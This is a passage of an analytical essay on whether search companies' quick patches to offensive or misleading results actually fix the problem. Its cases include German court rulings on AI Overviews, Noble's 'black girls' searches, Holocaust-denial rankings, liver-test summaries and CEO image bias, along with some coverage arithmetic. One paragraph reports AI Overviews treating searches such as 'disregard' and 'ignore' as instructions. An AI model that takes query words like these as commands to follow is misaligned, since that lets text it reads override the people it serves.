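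The publisher's lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the hearing, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. Google argued that the original text was gone and that there was no longer any danger of a repeat.

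The court rejected this in LG München I (2026), treating the overview as Google's own statement and holding the company directly liable for it. The judges said the 2013 ruling did not apply because autocomplete helps people ask a question, whereas an overview formulates an answer. They also thought Google could check an overview by comparing it with the pages it was based on. They did not decide whether a duty to check might begin only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained twice.

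Switching off the one answer wasn't enough either, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026). The court reasoned that nobody can see exactly how the model arrives at its text, so it might produce something similar again. The publisher's evidence supports this, since the accusation had already come back in new words. The order therefore bars Google from repeating eight claims about the publisher, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. To obey it, Google has to stop each claim however its model phrases it. That is a harder and much broader correction than deleting a query from autocomplete's suggestions, even though it protects only one business.

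The law isn't settled. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court dismissed a trademark complaint about overviews that pointed shoppers to cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The court saw the overviews as a way of presenting search results, and their text had stayed close to the linked pages. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* notes that the BGH will have a chance to rule on AI-generated statements in a separate case from Hamm.

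For now, the practical effect may be that complaints take more work to handle. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a note by another law firm, points out that the Munich judges didn't limit the duty to obvious violations. After a complaint, a company may have to check whether the sources support what the model wrote. Its engineers would then at least learn whether the search or the summary had gone wrong, which they wouldn't learn from deleting the overview.

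### What happens after the removal

The main objection to quick removal is that it can lead the company to drop the matter without its engineers ever hearing about it. Once the suggestion is gone, the person who complained is satisfied, the newspaper has its follow-up story, and under the 2013 rule a court has nothing left to order.

An experiment by AlgorithmWatch somewhat supports this worry. In 2020, after a decade of lawsuits, Kayser-Bril ran 33 queries about seven individuals and five groups of people, in three languages, on four search engines. The search engines returned 5,365 suggestions, including almost one slanderous or demeaning suggestion per query. Yahoo was the worst by a wide margin. The complaints and removals had evidently not led the companies to fix the general problem. The experiment can't show that the removals were the reason, because the companies might have done just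 as little without them.

When a user reports an insult, Hazen and colleagues at Microsoft want moderators to block that query immediately and engineers to update the detection model so that it also stops the same insult about other people. Part of their reason is fairness. If most of a search engine's users lean towards one party, they will report more insults to politicians they like, and a company that only removed what people reported would end up protecting one side. Lauren Weinstein had a similar fear of outside pressure but concluded that Google should make no exceptions for individual results.

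Supporters of immediate removal also see block lists as one layer among several. A block list stops what people have already reported, a grammar stops common variations, and a classifier may stop insults that nobody has reported yet. They see little sense in choosing between a patch and a systemic fix, since each covers some of what the other misses.

This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on the company taking the second step of updating the model, and outsiders can rarely check whether it has. The researchers recommend the update but don't say how often Bing's engineers do it. When AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft its data, a spokesperson said the company had "taken actions on those flagged" and was checking that the actions had worked, but didn't mention any change to the system that had produced the suggestions.

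## The case that patches hide the problem

Microsoft told AlgorithmWatch that it had acted on the flagged suggestions. Many critics of patching distrust this kind of answer, though for different reasons. Some think companies patch to protect their reputations and leave the cause alone, so they want much bigger changes. Others worry about a company secretly editing what billions of people see, and want it to edit less, or at least to edit openly.

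### The results for "black girls"

Safiya Noble, a professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, first searched Google for "black girls" in 2009, after a friend told her to. The results shocked her, but she assumed they were an aberration. In 2011 she was looking for activities for her stepdaughter and some cousins, tried the same search, and got a page full of pornography with the children a few feet away. She describes the research that followed in *Algorithms of Oppression* (Noble, 2018).

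Noble said in an interview for The Markup's *Are Journalists and Researchers the Real Content Moderators?* (2020) that the pornographic site at the top of the results in 2009 had gone out of business by 2011, and another had taken its place. She didn't present this as a test of patching, but it works as one because a site that closes drops out of the results much as if Google had deleted it, and the algorithm replaced this one with another pornographic site.

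Most of Noble's professors blamed user error, and other people insisted that search only showed what was on the web. Noble thinks popularity is a poor explanation, because she hadn't typed "porn" or "sex". A ranking that learns from clicks could have produced that page if most people who typed "black girls" wanted pornography. But this wouldn't answer her deeper objection that a minority has no control over how a search engine represents it if the majority decides the ranking.

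She mostly blames Google's business. She told Adams (2021), in *How Google Search Can Serve Up Racist Results*, that search engines are advertising platforms that favour whoever pays the most to get content onto the first page. Google sells advertisements, but its stated policy is that "no one can buy better placement in the search results", as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Misquoted and misunderstood*. Her description blurs buying placement with spending money on designing pages that rank well, which companies can do. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, made this narrower point about content to The Markup (2020), a news outlet that investigates technology companies. Shambo thought porn companies had probably done the most to create content that Google could associate with "Black girls", and that there was too little other content to show. She wanted Google to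 change its algorithm and Black-owned businesses to publish more.

Noble wrote about the results in Bitch magazine in 2012. Google soon fixed them without any official statement, and by 2020 the search led to nonprofits such as Black Girls Code and Black Girls Rock. That's a real improvement for a child searching now. Google may have patched this one query or improved its algorithm, and new pages from such groups may have helped, but outsiders can't tell which. Noble suspects a patch. She told Adams that when a terrible result causes a public relations crisis, Google's staff "just down-rank that content".

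### Google's advertising keyword tool

Her suspicion gained some support in 2020 from another Google product, Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms for advertisers to target. When reporters at The Markup entered "Black girls", the tool returned 435 suggestions, and Google's own filter flagged 203 of them as "adult ideas". Many of the other 232 would also have led to pornography. Most of the suggestions for "Latina girls" and "Asian girls" were pornographic too, and the same was true for boys of those ethnicities. "White girls" and "White boys" returned no suggestions.

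Eight years after Google fixed the search results, the same association was still in the tool it used to sell advertising. Google spokesperson Suzanne Blackburn said that the filters "did not work as intended" and that the company had removed the terms and was looking into how to prevent a repeat. She didn't explain the blank results for white children.

Google appears to have responded by blocking every combination of a race or ethnicity with "boys" or "girls". This covered much more than deleting the worst suggestions one at a time, but it made one of the original problems worse. The Markup had complained that the tool offered too few ordinary suggestions to marketers trying to reach young Black, Latino and Asian people, and after the block it offered them none.

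Noble doubted that most of Google's engineers knew "what part of the code to fix". She was guessing, but engineers who knew an output was bad without knowing why it appeared would probably correct only that output. Or they may have understood the cause and thought a proper repair wasn't worth the effort.

The tool had embarrassed Google before. BuzzFeed News' *Google Allowed Advertisers To Target People Searching Racist Phrases* describes how reporters typed "White people ruin" into Google's ad-buying system in 2017. Google suggested "black people ruin neighborhoods" as a keyword and let their campaign go live.

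In each case, reporters did the checking. Julia Angwin, The Markup's editor-in-chief, asked Noble whether people like them had become content moderators for technology companies. Noble replied that journalists and scholars were doing the companies' moral and ethical work "for zero compensation" and without acknowledgement. Angwin described a cycle in which a reporter finds something bad, the company apologises and removes it, and the same thing comes back weeks or months later.

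Google says it has had a permanent team working on offensive results for years, so it apparently doesn't rely only on volunteers. But anyone who remembered the old complaint could have found this failure by typing the same two words into the advertising tool.

### Carole Cadwalladr on search and public knowledge

Carole Cadwalladr, whose reporting led Google to remove "are jews evil" from autocomplete in 2016, was more concerned with what people come to believe. Friedman's *Google 'Responsible' for Dissemination of Holocaust Denial* summarises two articles Cadwalladr wrote that December. She argued that right-wing extremists had gamed Google's algorithm so that their pages appeared as authoritative answers to questions such as "Did the Holocaust happen?" Because Google writes the code that determines what counts as authority, she held it responsible for the result. She thought Google's refusal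 to accept that responsibility endangered history and democracy as well as civility.

Cadwalladr also used money to do what Google said it couldn't. She bought an advertisement titled "The Holocaust really happened – 6 million Jews really did die" that linked to Wikipedia, and it appeared above the neo-Nazi site, according to The Forward's *How to Hurt Holocaust Denial Online?* An advertisement doesn't change the ranking underneath, so this was also a patch, and it would last only as long as somebody kept paying for it.

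Google changed its algorithm before the end of the year, and the denial site lost first place. A month later, The Forward's *On Holocaust Remembrance Day, Google Search Still Helps Deniers* called the change "a cosmetic fix to a particularly narrow search". The search journalist Danny Sullivan had reached a similar view in Search Engine Land's *Google's top results for 'Did the Holocaust happen' now expunged*. He praised Cadwalladr and thought Google had made a real change, but he called it "a fairly weak fix" because the company had rushed it. He expected the fix to improve but still miss many other bad searches, since rare queries are hard to solve in general.

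Google had promised systemic changes, but its critics got what looked from outside like a patch. They therefore complained that it covered too few searches. An engineer can change the algorithm under pressure and still help hardly anyone except the people who type the query a newspaper reported.

Mulligan and Griffin (2018), in *Rescripting Search to Respect the Right to Truth*, studied the same dispute. They found that search companies tend to resist such complaints by offering explanations and advice, which leave publishers and searchers responsible for changing the results. They proposed a "bearing witness" script for searches about atrocities. The search engine would rely on factual accounts from expert public bodies, so its staff wouldn't have to decide what happened. The script would cover a whole class of queries, but only where such a body has established the facts.

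Google hired Sullivan later in 2017 as its first Search Liaison, a job that includes answering complaints in public. Griffin and Lurie (2022), in *Search quality complaints and imaginary repair*, coded six months of the liaison's replies on Twitter. They concluded that the replies defended how search works, responded to complaints with what they call repair, and drew boundaries that limited the criticism. This supports the view that fixing a result partly serves to manage the company's reputation, though it doesn't rule out that engineers did useful work after those exchanges.

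### Google's testimony to Congress

Noble and Cadwalladr wanted Google to take more responsibility for its results, but many Republicans in Congress thought it was already interfering too much. When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, appeared before the House Judiciary Committee on 11 December 2018, its chairman, Bob Goodlatte, wanted to know how the company decides what is objectionable. Roll Call's *Google Would Make the NSA Blush, Says Republican at Hill Grilling* (2018) reports that he also raised allegations that biased rankings could shift votes.

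Pichai (2018) said in *Written Testimony of Sundar Pichai* that he led Google "without political bias", but he didn't mention manual changes to search results. He addressed them when Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, asked why an image search for "idiot" returned pictures of Donald Trump. Pichai explained how Google ranks results and said "we don't manually intervene on any particular search result" (PhoneArena, *Google CEO Pichai speaks to Congress, explains why Trump appears*). He also said that individual employees couldn't manipulate the results, and pointed to the guidelines Google publishes for its raters (Fox News, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai in the hot seat on Capitol Hill*).

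Taken literally, Pichai's statement about manual intervention was too strong, because Google's staff did intervene manually over spam, autocomplete predictions and featured snippets. He may have meant only that nobody rearranges the ordinary results to suit their politics, which would be a reasonable defence. But a legislator who didn't already know about the exceptions wouldn't have learned of them from his answer.

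### The Wall Street Journal's investigation

In November 2019 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of how Google interferes with its search results. The reporters conducted more than 100 interviews and compared Google's results with those of Bing and DuckDuckGo. According to Gizmodo, they found that Google had made 3,200 changes to its algorithms in 2018, up from 500 in 2010.

The Journal's most serious claim was that Google keeps blacklists that remove certain sites or stop them from appearing in some types of results, "despite publicly denying doing so". These were supposedly separate from its legal removals and anti-spam measures. The Journal also reported that engineers used algorithms and blacklists to filter inflammatory autocomplete suggestions on subjects such as abortion and immigration. It also claimed that Google had changed its ranking on behalf of eBay, a major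 advertiser.

Google told Search Engine Land that it had been "very public and transparent" about these subjects, including its autocomplete policies and its guidelines for raters. It said it changed search to benefit users, not because of commercial relationships. It also dismissed much of the article as "old, incomplete anecdotes", many of them from before its current policies.

Barry Schwartz, who wrote the Search Engine Land piece and had covered Google for 16 years, thought almost everything in the investigation was wrong. He objected that the Journal had tested only 17 terms over 17 days, out of billions of queries, and that its evidence for the blacklists came from anonymous sources. A search consultant told him that the Journal had misquoted an off-the-record conversation. Schwartz defended the autocomplete removals, arguing that they applied published policies and that any adult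 could see why those policies were needed.

Some of these criticisms are fair. Seventeen terms are weak evidence about search as a whole, and a difference between Google and Bing doesn't show whether a person or an algorithm caused it. The count of algorithm changes is also weak evidence of meddling, since Google's engineers had always recommended changing the algorithm instead of single results. But Schwartz's remark that he had never seen evidence of a blacklist doesn't prove much, because people outside the company wouldn't normally see one.

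### Who gains from secrecy

Google did have at least one such list, though it governed advertising, not search results. The Markup's *Google Has a Secret Blocklist that Hides YouTube Hate Videos from Advertisers* (2021) describes a test of 86 hate-related terms in the tool that finds videos for advertisers. Google blocked fewer than a third of the terms. It blocked another 44 after reporters contacted it, and 11 more after they asked again.

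The reporters could detect the list because Google's system responded differently to blocked terms and to terms with no related videos. The new blocks removed that difference, so a banned slogan now got the same response as gibberish. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) argued that this would make the investigation harder to repeat. Besides finding gaps in the list, the method had shown which terms Google did block. The second part of the series, The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021), reported that advertisers couldn't use "Black Lives Matter" to find videos but could use "White lives matter".

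Schwartz defends secrecy about the ranking algorithm partly because Google has competitors and partly because openness helps people get around the rules. The second reason is strong for ranking, because a spammer who knew the weight of every signal could design pages to match. It is much weaker for the disguised blocks. An extremist who gets no videos for one slogan will try another spelling whatever the reason for the empty response, so only someone checking Google's decisions needs to know whether the company blocked the term.

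People who object to hidden editing also have to answer Grimmelmann's point that Google was an editor all along. John Bowers, who discussed search with the Journal, said that building such a service takes "tens of thousands of really, really complicated human decisions", as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How Google Interferes With Its Search Algorithms and Changes Your Results* (2019). If so, Google can't meet a demand to stop making choices about what people see. But this doesn't excuse keeping those choices secret, and it supports Cadwalladr's claim that Google is responsible for the ranking even when nobody has edited it by hand.

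### What users want

Shagun Jhaver, who studies online platforms at Rutgers University, interviewed 20 regular search engine users about what they thought of the moderation of autocomplete. The interviews were semi-structured, so he prepared questions but could follow up on the answers. He then looked for recurring themes in what they said.

*Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (Jhaver, 2026) reports broad agreement among participants that companies should remove plainly inappropriate suggestions, such as those leading to illegal content. Participants also wanted companies to regulate fake news and stereotypes about groups. They had more trouble with borderline cases, where they wanted both good information and a range of views but couldn't say how a company should balance the two. They held the platforms mainly responsible and expected more moderation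 from search engines than from social media.

All 20 participants agreed that the tools for reporting a suggestion were hard to find. People who reported one wanted regular updates on the review and an explanation of the outcome. Participants also asked to see the sources behind each suggestion, and many wanted their own controls, including ways to block or mute suggestions and filter out particular words.

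Twenty interviews can't show how common these views are, and people may ask for controls they would never use. Personal filters would also do little to address Noble's or Cadwalladr's concerns, because when someone mutes "are jews evil", everybody else still sees it. The filters do suit people who object to Google's power, because each user decides what to hide and nobody loses access to anything.

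### What a public log would cost

Google already publishes rules for removing autocomplete suggestions, but they don't show how staff apply them. A public log could list each removal with its date, the rule behind it and whether it followed a complaint. That would probably satisfy much of the objection to hidden editing, particularly if people could appeal. Noble and Cadwalladr would have reason to also ask why the bad output appeared and whether engineers had changed anything else. If a log had included those details for "black girls", people might have known in 2012 whether anyone had checked the advertising tool. Noble would still object to the advertising business itself, which a log wouldn't change.

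Google would have good reasons to resist publishing a complete log. Some entries would repeat the harm. An entry recording that staff had removed "fraud" after R.S.'s name, for example, would publish the accusation he went to court to remove. Google could leave out names, but then outsiders couldn't check those entries. Lists of blocked slogans would also show which spellings still worked, although publishing them a few months late would make them less useful for evasion. And if search engines indexed the log, its pages could become new matches for the phrases Google was trying to suppress, so Google would have to keep them out of the index.

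Explaining every decision would also take a lot of staff time. Where a single rule blocks many queries, Google would have to log the rule and perhaps a few examples. The examples would need to include harmless queries that the rule blocks, or readers would get too favourable an impression of it. It would take less work to publish totals and broad reasons and let independent auditors inspect the full log. Google might accept that more readily, but people who distrust the company would want a say in choosing the auditors.

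Google can also disclose its doubts on the results page without removing anything, as it did with its notice about "Jew" in 2004. Pasquale, in *Asterisk Revisited*, considers letting a person harmed by the results post a reply there, or at least an asterisk that links to one. Cadwalladr had to buy space for hers. But users who see a notice can still be left unsure why it appeared. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) examined the banners Google places on searches with low-quality results. A search for "vril lizards", mythical parasites said to control celebrities' brains, often produced a banner. A search for "vril lizard" produced one only when the phrase was in quotation marks, and that banner was gone by the next day.

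## Does a patch hold when the wording changes or time passes?

Quotation marks around the query "vril lizard" determined whether Google showed its banner, and the banner was gone a day later. Corrections to the results themselves can be just as fragile. Testing a correction means asking the same question in other words and asking it again weeks later. Search companies don't publish such tests for individual complaints, so most of the evidence comes from journalists and researchers who went back to check a few famous failures.

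### "Did the Holocaust happen"

In mid-December 2016, the top Google result for "did the holocaust happen" was a page titled "Top 10 reasons why the holocaust didn't happen" on Stormfront, a white supremacist site. Wikipedia and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum ranked below it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Did the Holocaust happen'?* reports that Google told Forbes it was saddened that hate organisations still existed, but that it removed results only for reasons such as illegal content or malware. Google had given much the same reasons in 2009 over the picture of Michelle Obama.

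Search journalist Danny Sullivan watched the order change in the early hours of Tuesday 20 December. At about 1 a.m. his iPad showed the museum first and Stormfront second. By 2:45 his desktop computer showed the new order too, but his iPhone still showed the old one. He explained in Search Engine Land's *Official* that a ranking change can take a few days to reach all of Google's data centres. Google confirmed that day that it had improved its algorithm, much sooner than Sullivan had expected. Roberts (2016), in *Google Demotes Holocaust Denial and Hate Sites in Update to Algorithm*, also found the museum in first place that afternoon.

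The new ranking didn't last. By Thursday Stormfront was often ahead of the museum again, and sometimes first. When it was second, it was often only because Sullivan's own article about the affair had moved above it. He wrote that the change "isn't doing the intended job". By 24 December the denial page had dropped to about halfway down the second page of results. On 27 December it returned to the first page, below the museum and other sites. Sullivan, who had objected to the page outranking reliable ones, thought this was acceptable because people who want to rebut deniers may need to read them.

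Barry Schwartz, who also covered the controversy, doubted that Google had changed anything. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updated Their Algorithm For "Did The Holocaust Happen?" Controversy?* (2016), he reported that all but one of the tools that track Google's rankings showed no major movement after 15 December. He attributed most of the reshuffling to news stories about the controversy. He also wondered whether Google had changed only "a really small set of queries", and he told the Guardian that the announcement looked like public relations.

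Sullivan disagreed in Search Engine Land. He had watched the query for more than a week, and well-established pages were now changing position in a way they hadn't before. Google had also given itself time by promising a thorough solution later, so it had no reason to invent a quick one. And he had noticed that the featured snippet for another search, "are black people smart", had disappeared, probably because somebody removed it by hand. But the page it came from had dropped from the top of the ordinary links to the second page of results, which removing the snippet would not have caused.

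Both accounts could be true if Google made a real change that affected very few searches, since tools that track overall rankings could easily miss it. Nobody outside Google could separate the change's effect from everything else happening that week. Reporters were publishing stories that ranked for the query, and somebody was buying ads for the museum, which may have led people to link to it. John Doherty, a search-ranking specialist, had built a site called Did The Holocaust Happen to compete with the deniers, and Sullivan once saw it in second place.

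This was possible because few people made the search. According to Google's advertising data, it was made about 300 times a day, compared with about 15,000 for "holocaust". The top results for "holocaust" included no denial pages. Sullivan pointed out that rare searches are easier to influence because fewer relevant pages compete for the top places. He also thought the denial page had lasted so long partly because hardly anyone who would object to it had ever typed the question.

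The correction affected a few hundred people a day, and it seems to have lasted. In February 2018, Jerz noted in *Google Autocomplete Still Makes Hateful Autocorrect Suggestions* that the top result for a Holocaust search no longer led to a denier's site. Bing had handled "did the holocaust happen" well throughout, yet Sullivan found that its first result for "was the holocaust a hoax" was a page arguing that it was a hoax. A search engine can do well on one wording and badly on another without anybody having patched either, which complicates every test of whether a patch holds when the wording changes.

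### AI Overviews on liver tests

Doctors look for disease in liver blood tests by comparing each result with the range expected in a healthy person. In early 2025 the British Liver Trust, a charity, noticed that Google's AI Overviews were giving misleading ranges. The summaries listed many numbers without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Many people with liver disease have no symptoms until a late stage (British Liver Trust, 2026), so someone with serious disease might compare a result with the wrong numbers, decide it was normal and skip a follow-up appointment.

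On 11 January 2026, the Guardian reported that Google had removed the summaries for two queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". But the summaries still appeared for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" ("lft" stands for liver function test). The patch had very low coverage, since anyone who knows the abbreviation might use it.

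A few hours later these had gone too. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* describes checks that day in which none of the tested variations produced a summary. In several cases the Guardian's article was the top result. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) found that the two original queries still produced no summaries on Tuesday morning. However, Google still invited people to ask AI Mode the same questions, so another model-written answer was one click away.

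The second disappearance has at least three possible explanations. Staff may have added the Guardian's two rewordings to a block list, or a broader change may still have been spreading through Google's systems when the reporters tried those rewordings. The summaries may also have been appearing only intermittently. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) audited 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. They found AI Overviews on 84 percent of the results pages, and how often the summaries appeared depended on the type of question. Two wordings of the same question can thus get different treatment even if nobody has intervened.

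Once the Guardian had printed its rewordings, they were no longer a fair test, because an employee could have fixed both by adding them to a list and the later checks would have come out the same. Testing whether Google had fixed the wider problem would have required wordings that the newspaper hadn't published. On 29 January the British Liver Trust was still warning that a differently worded question might bring up a misleading summary, though it gave no example. It also said Google had "adjusted" the summaries, which suggests that some may have come back in corrected form.

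Google wouldn't say what it had done. Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* quotes the company as saying, "We do not comment on individual removals within Search". Google added that its clinicians had reviewed the examples it was sent and found the information in many of them "not inaccurate". If it thought the same of the liver ranges, its engineers had little reason to change the system that produced them.

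A fix aimed at a whole class of inputs can also miss some of them. In May 2026, AI Overviews mistook searches such as "disregard" and "ignore" for instructions, and Google told Android Authority that a fix would arrive soon. Three weeks later, Mehta (2026) reported in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* that whole phrases were causing similar trouble. Someone who searched for "you mean a lot to me" got a reply that read like flirting. Either the fix hadn't arrived, or it covered commands but not other things a person might say to a chatbot.

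Google has not withdrawn its summaries for health questions in general. In September 2026 Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent it 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4 percent of them. For some questions, the doctors had named a specific false or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2 percent of the summaries for those questions contained it. A language model marked the summaries, though it agrees with doctors about as well as they agree with one another. The questions averaged 44 words, far longer than "lft reference range", so the study didn't re-test the liver correction. But eight months after that correction, false or harmful claims were still common in health summaries.

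### Adding a country to "CEO"

The most careful test of rewording involved image search. In 2015, researchers at the University of Washington found that image searches for various occupations, including "CEO", returned too few women. They also found that such pictures can shift people's ideas about who does a job. Google then changed the results for "CEO" and some other occupations. *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (Feng and Shah, 2022) tested whether the change extended beyond those search terms.

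Feng and Shah chose ten occupations, including nurse, engineer and truck driver, and searched for each one with and without "United States" after it. They used Google and the leading search engines of China, South Korea and Russia (Baidu, Naver and Yandex), and saved up to 200 images from each search. Amazon's face-recognition software sorted the people in the pictures into men and women. When it found faces in fewer than half of the images, paid workers did the sorting instead. They then compared the results with official American employment figures.

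Google's pictures for "CEO" now included about as many women as the employment figures would suggest, but the top pictures were almost all of men for "CEO United States" and all of men for "CEO UK". Bing had the same problem. Writing out "chief executive officer" also changed the proportion of women. The gaps were widest near the top of the results, where most people look, and tended to shrink as Feng and Shah counted more images.

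They scored each search by comparing the share of women among the first image, the first two, the first three and so on with women's real share of that job, and then averaging the differences. They measured each difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and rises as they differ more. If women hold 30 percent of the jobs but appear in 10 percent of the pictures, the divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.15. On Google, "software developer United States" scored 0.189 and "CEO United States" 0.172, but "engineer United States" scored only 0.04.

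Feng and Shah conclude that search companies correct this bias in a "hit-or-miss" way, which Shah called a "whack-a-mole" approach in a University of Washington article about the research. They showed that the improvement for "CEO" didn't extend to close variants, but it's less certain that Google had patched only that word. The two searches may differ because "CEO United States" brings up photographs of the people who run large American companies, most of whom are men, while "CEO" brings up posed stock photographs. Adding the country also changed the results on Baidu, Naver and Yandex, although Feng and Shah specifically describe only Google and Bing as having corrected "CEO". They also had no measurement of "CEO United States" from before Google's correction, so those results may have improved too, but by less.

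Feng and Shah also tried a correction that doesn't depend on the exact wording. Their program works down the list of images, checks at each place whether men or women are underrepresented so far compared with their real share of the job, and moves up the next picture of the underrepresented group. This cut the score for "CEO United States" from 0.172 to 0.021. A search engine would still need to recognise that a query was about an occupation and have employment figures for it. Feng and Shah also ran the program on saved results, not on a live search engine.

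### Autocomplete a year later

Google removed "are jews evil" from its autocomplete suggestions in December 2016. Less than six weeks later, the writer Sarah Kendzior posted screenshots of other suggestions, including "nazis are cool", "Adolf Hitler is my idol" and "the KKK is not racist" (The Daily Dot, 2017).

Wired ran a larger re-test in February 2018. The Outline's *Is Google... evil?* lists seven openings that still led to offensive suggestions, including "blacks are", "feminists are", "Hitler is" and "climate change is". Slashdot's *Google Autocomplete Still Makes Vile Suggestions* quotes several of the suggestions, including "Islamists are evil", "blacks are not oppressed" and "Hitler is my hero". The last nearly matches the suggestion Kendzior had found 13 months earlier, so if Google removed hers, the removal didn't cover this variant.

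Neither account of Wired's test mentions "are jews evil" returning as a suggestion, so that deletion appears to have held for 14 months. A block list should work this way, but people keep typing new queries that may become suggestions. Gingras, speaking for Google at a hearing that month, described the searches behind autocomplete as "a live and vibrant corpus that changes everyday" (quoted by Jerz).

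Wired chose openings that were likely to end badly, so its results don't measure how common offensive suggestions were. They do suggest two reasons for the ones it found. At the time, Google's rule on hateful suggestions covered only groups defined by a list of traits such as race, religion and gender. Feminists arguably weren't on that list, so the rule had a gap. But race was on it, so if "blacks are not oppressed" counted as hateful, the filters had missed something the rule already banned. In April 2018 Google extended the rule to hateful or prejudiced suggestions about any individual or group, which closed the gap but didn't by itself help the filters recognise more phrases.

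### How much a short list can stop

Blocking a few wordings can still help despite these cases, because some wordings are far more common than others. Suppose that 1,000 wordings trigger the same failure, and that the second most common gets half as many searches as the most common, the third gets a third as many, and so on. Language often roughly follows this pattern, known as Zipf's law.

The share of failure-causing searches that a block list stops is the sum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, up to the last blocked wording, divided by the same sum for all 1,000 wordings. The sum is about 2.93 for the first 10 wordings, 5.19 for the first 100 and 7.49 for all 1,000, so blocking the top 10 stops about 39 percent of these searches and blocking the top 100 stops about 69 percent. The other 900 wordings account for the remaining 31 percent, and the rarest accounts for roughly one search in 7,500.

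A company that blocked the 10 most-searched wordings could truthfully report that it had stopped 39 percent of the bad outputs, because those wordings account for 39 percent of the searches. A critic who picked one of the 1,000 wordings at random would still have a 99 percent chance of finding the failure.

The result depends heavily on how unevenly people use the wordings, and on how many there are:

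| How people's searches are spread | Top 10 blocked | Top 100 blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 1,000 wordings | 1% | 10% |
| In proportion to 1/rank, over 1,000 wordings | 39% | 69% |
| In proportion to 1/rank, over 100,000 wordings | 24% | 43% |
| In proportion to 1/rank², over 1,000 wordings | 94% | 99% |

These figures also assume that staff know which wordings are most common and block them in that order. A search company can count its own queries, but it first has to recognise which ones cause the failure. If it acts only on complaints, it blocks whichever wordings people happened to report. Under the 1/rank pattern, blocking only the 50th most common wording would stop about 0.3 percent of the bad outputs.

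The calculation also treats every search as equally harmful and assumes that nobody who gets a blank result rewords the search. Some people surely do, which would lower the true coverage. And it assumes a fixed set of wordings, although Google receives many new queries each day. News coverage can change which wordings are most common. "Did the holocaust happen" was a rare search until newspapers printed it, and for a few weeks afterwards a patch for that exact wording probably covered much more of the traffic than before.

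### What repeated testing would add

In these cases, corrections held up better over time than they did across similar queries. The museum apparently stayed above the denial page for more than a year, and the suggestion "are jews evil" seems not to have returned, but queries similar to several of the corrected ones kept failing. All of these cases were famous, though, so Google had good reason to monitor them. A correction that nobody wrote about could lapse without anyone outside the company noticing.

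The evidence is also thin because most of the checks were done only once. Sullivan found that Google's results vary by device and from hour to hour. If a denial page appears one time in five, someone who searches once has an 80 percent chance of missing it, and it takes 14 independent checks to bring that chance below 5 percent. A few hundred automatic searches a day, starting before Google made its change, could have settled part of the argument between Sullivan and Schwartz.

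A good re-test would also include wordings that the testers had not published. For the liver summaries, they could have published 20 wordings and held back another 20 of the same kind. If only the published ones improved, Google had probably patched just those wordings, but if both sets improved, the correction extended beyond them. The testers would also need comparable questions that nobody had complained about, such as the normal range for kidney tests, to see how much the summaries change anyway. Researchers who edit facts inside language models routinely check their edits with rewordings.

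Hu and colleagues offer a useful model for choosing test questions. They took real queries from a public collection of Bing searches, sorted them by type, such as "how to" and yes-or-no questions, and kept the location, browser and settings the same. People judged nearly all the answers. They also tested whether an AI Overview would agree with the slant of a question, as Google's featured snippets once did with questions about reptiles as pets, and found no evidence of it. But they audited the system at only one point in time, so the audit would need repeating after Google's updates to show whether the answers had got worse.

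Automated tests can mislead, because a search company may not give a program the same results as a person. *Google Plays Dumb*, published in October 2026 by Nozzle, a firm that sells search-tracking data, reports that Google had been giving automated trackers results about only one word of the query. A search for "easy strawberry jam" returned links about a television series called Easy. From 16 September, this affected up to two fifths of results pages on some days. Agnoli and colleagues collected their health results through an automated service between 16 and 18 September, so their comparisons with Google's ordinary links may be unreliable. Their figure for harmful claims is probably sound, because the AI Overview in Nozzle's example still gave a recipe for jam.

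## What do broad fixes break?

A rule that catches every rewording of "are jews evil" will also catch some questions that nobody minds. A systemic fix can damage many outputs because it reaches many, although people usually complain that such fixes are slow. The damage is easy to overlook because users don't know when a harmless suggestion is missing, so they can't report it as they might report an insult.

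### Switching off every suggestion

Search engines that suggest nothing after "jews are" probably use what Hazen and colleagues call an N-strike rule. If the system finds at least N bad suggestions at the top of its list, where N is a number the company chooses, it shows none.

How much this helps depends on how many other bad suggestions could replace the ones a filter removes. Suppose an opening has 500 bad completions and 500 harmless ones. A filter that stops 99 percent of the bad ones leaves 5. If the system then picked ten of the remaining completions at random, the chance of including a bad one would be about 9 percent. But trolls look for misspellings that filters miss. If they get a fifth of the bad completions through, 100 remain and the chance rises to 84 percent. The N-strike rule cuts the chance to zero, but it also removes all 500 harmless completions.

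Removing only the insults from a list of search suggestions can make the rest look like campaign material, even if each removal is justified. Hazen and colleagues give the example of a polarising public figure whose suggestions begin with "is a liar", "is a joke" and "is evil". After a filter removes the insults, the list includes "is right", "is awesome" and "is king". The researchers propose showing only neutral suggestions, which would mean removing harmless praise as well.

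### A song, a book and a refuse service

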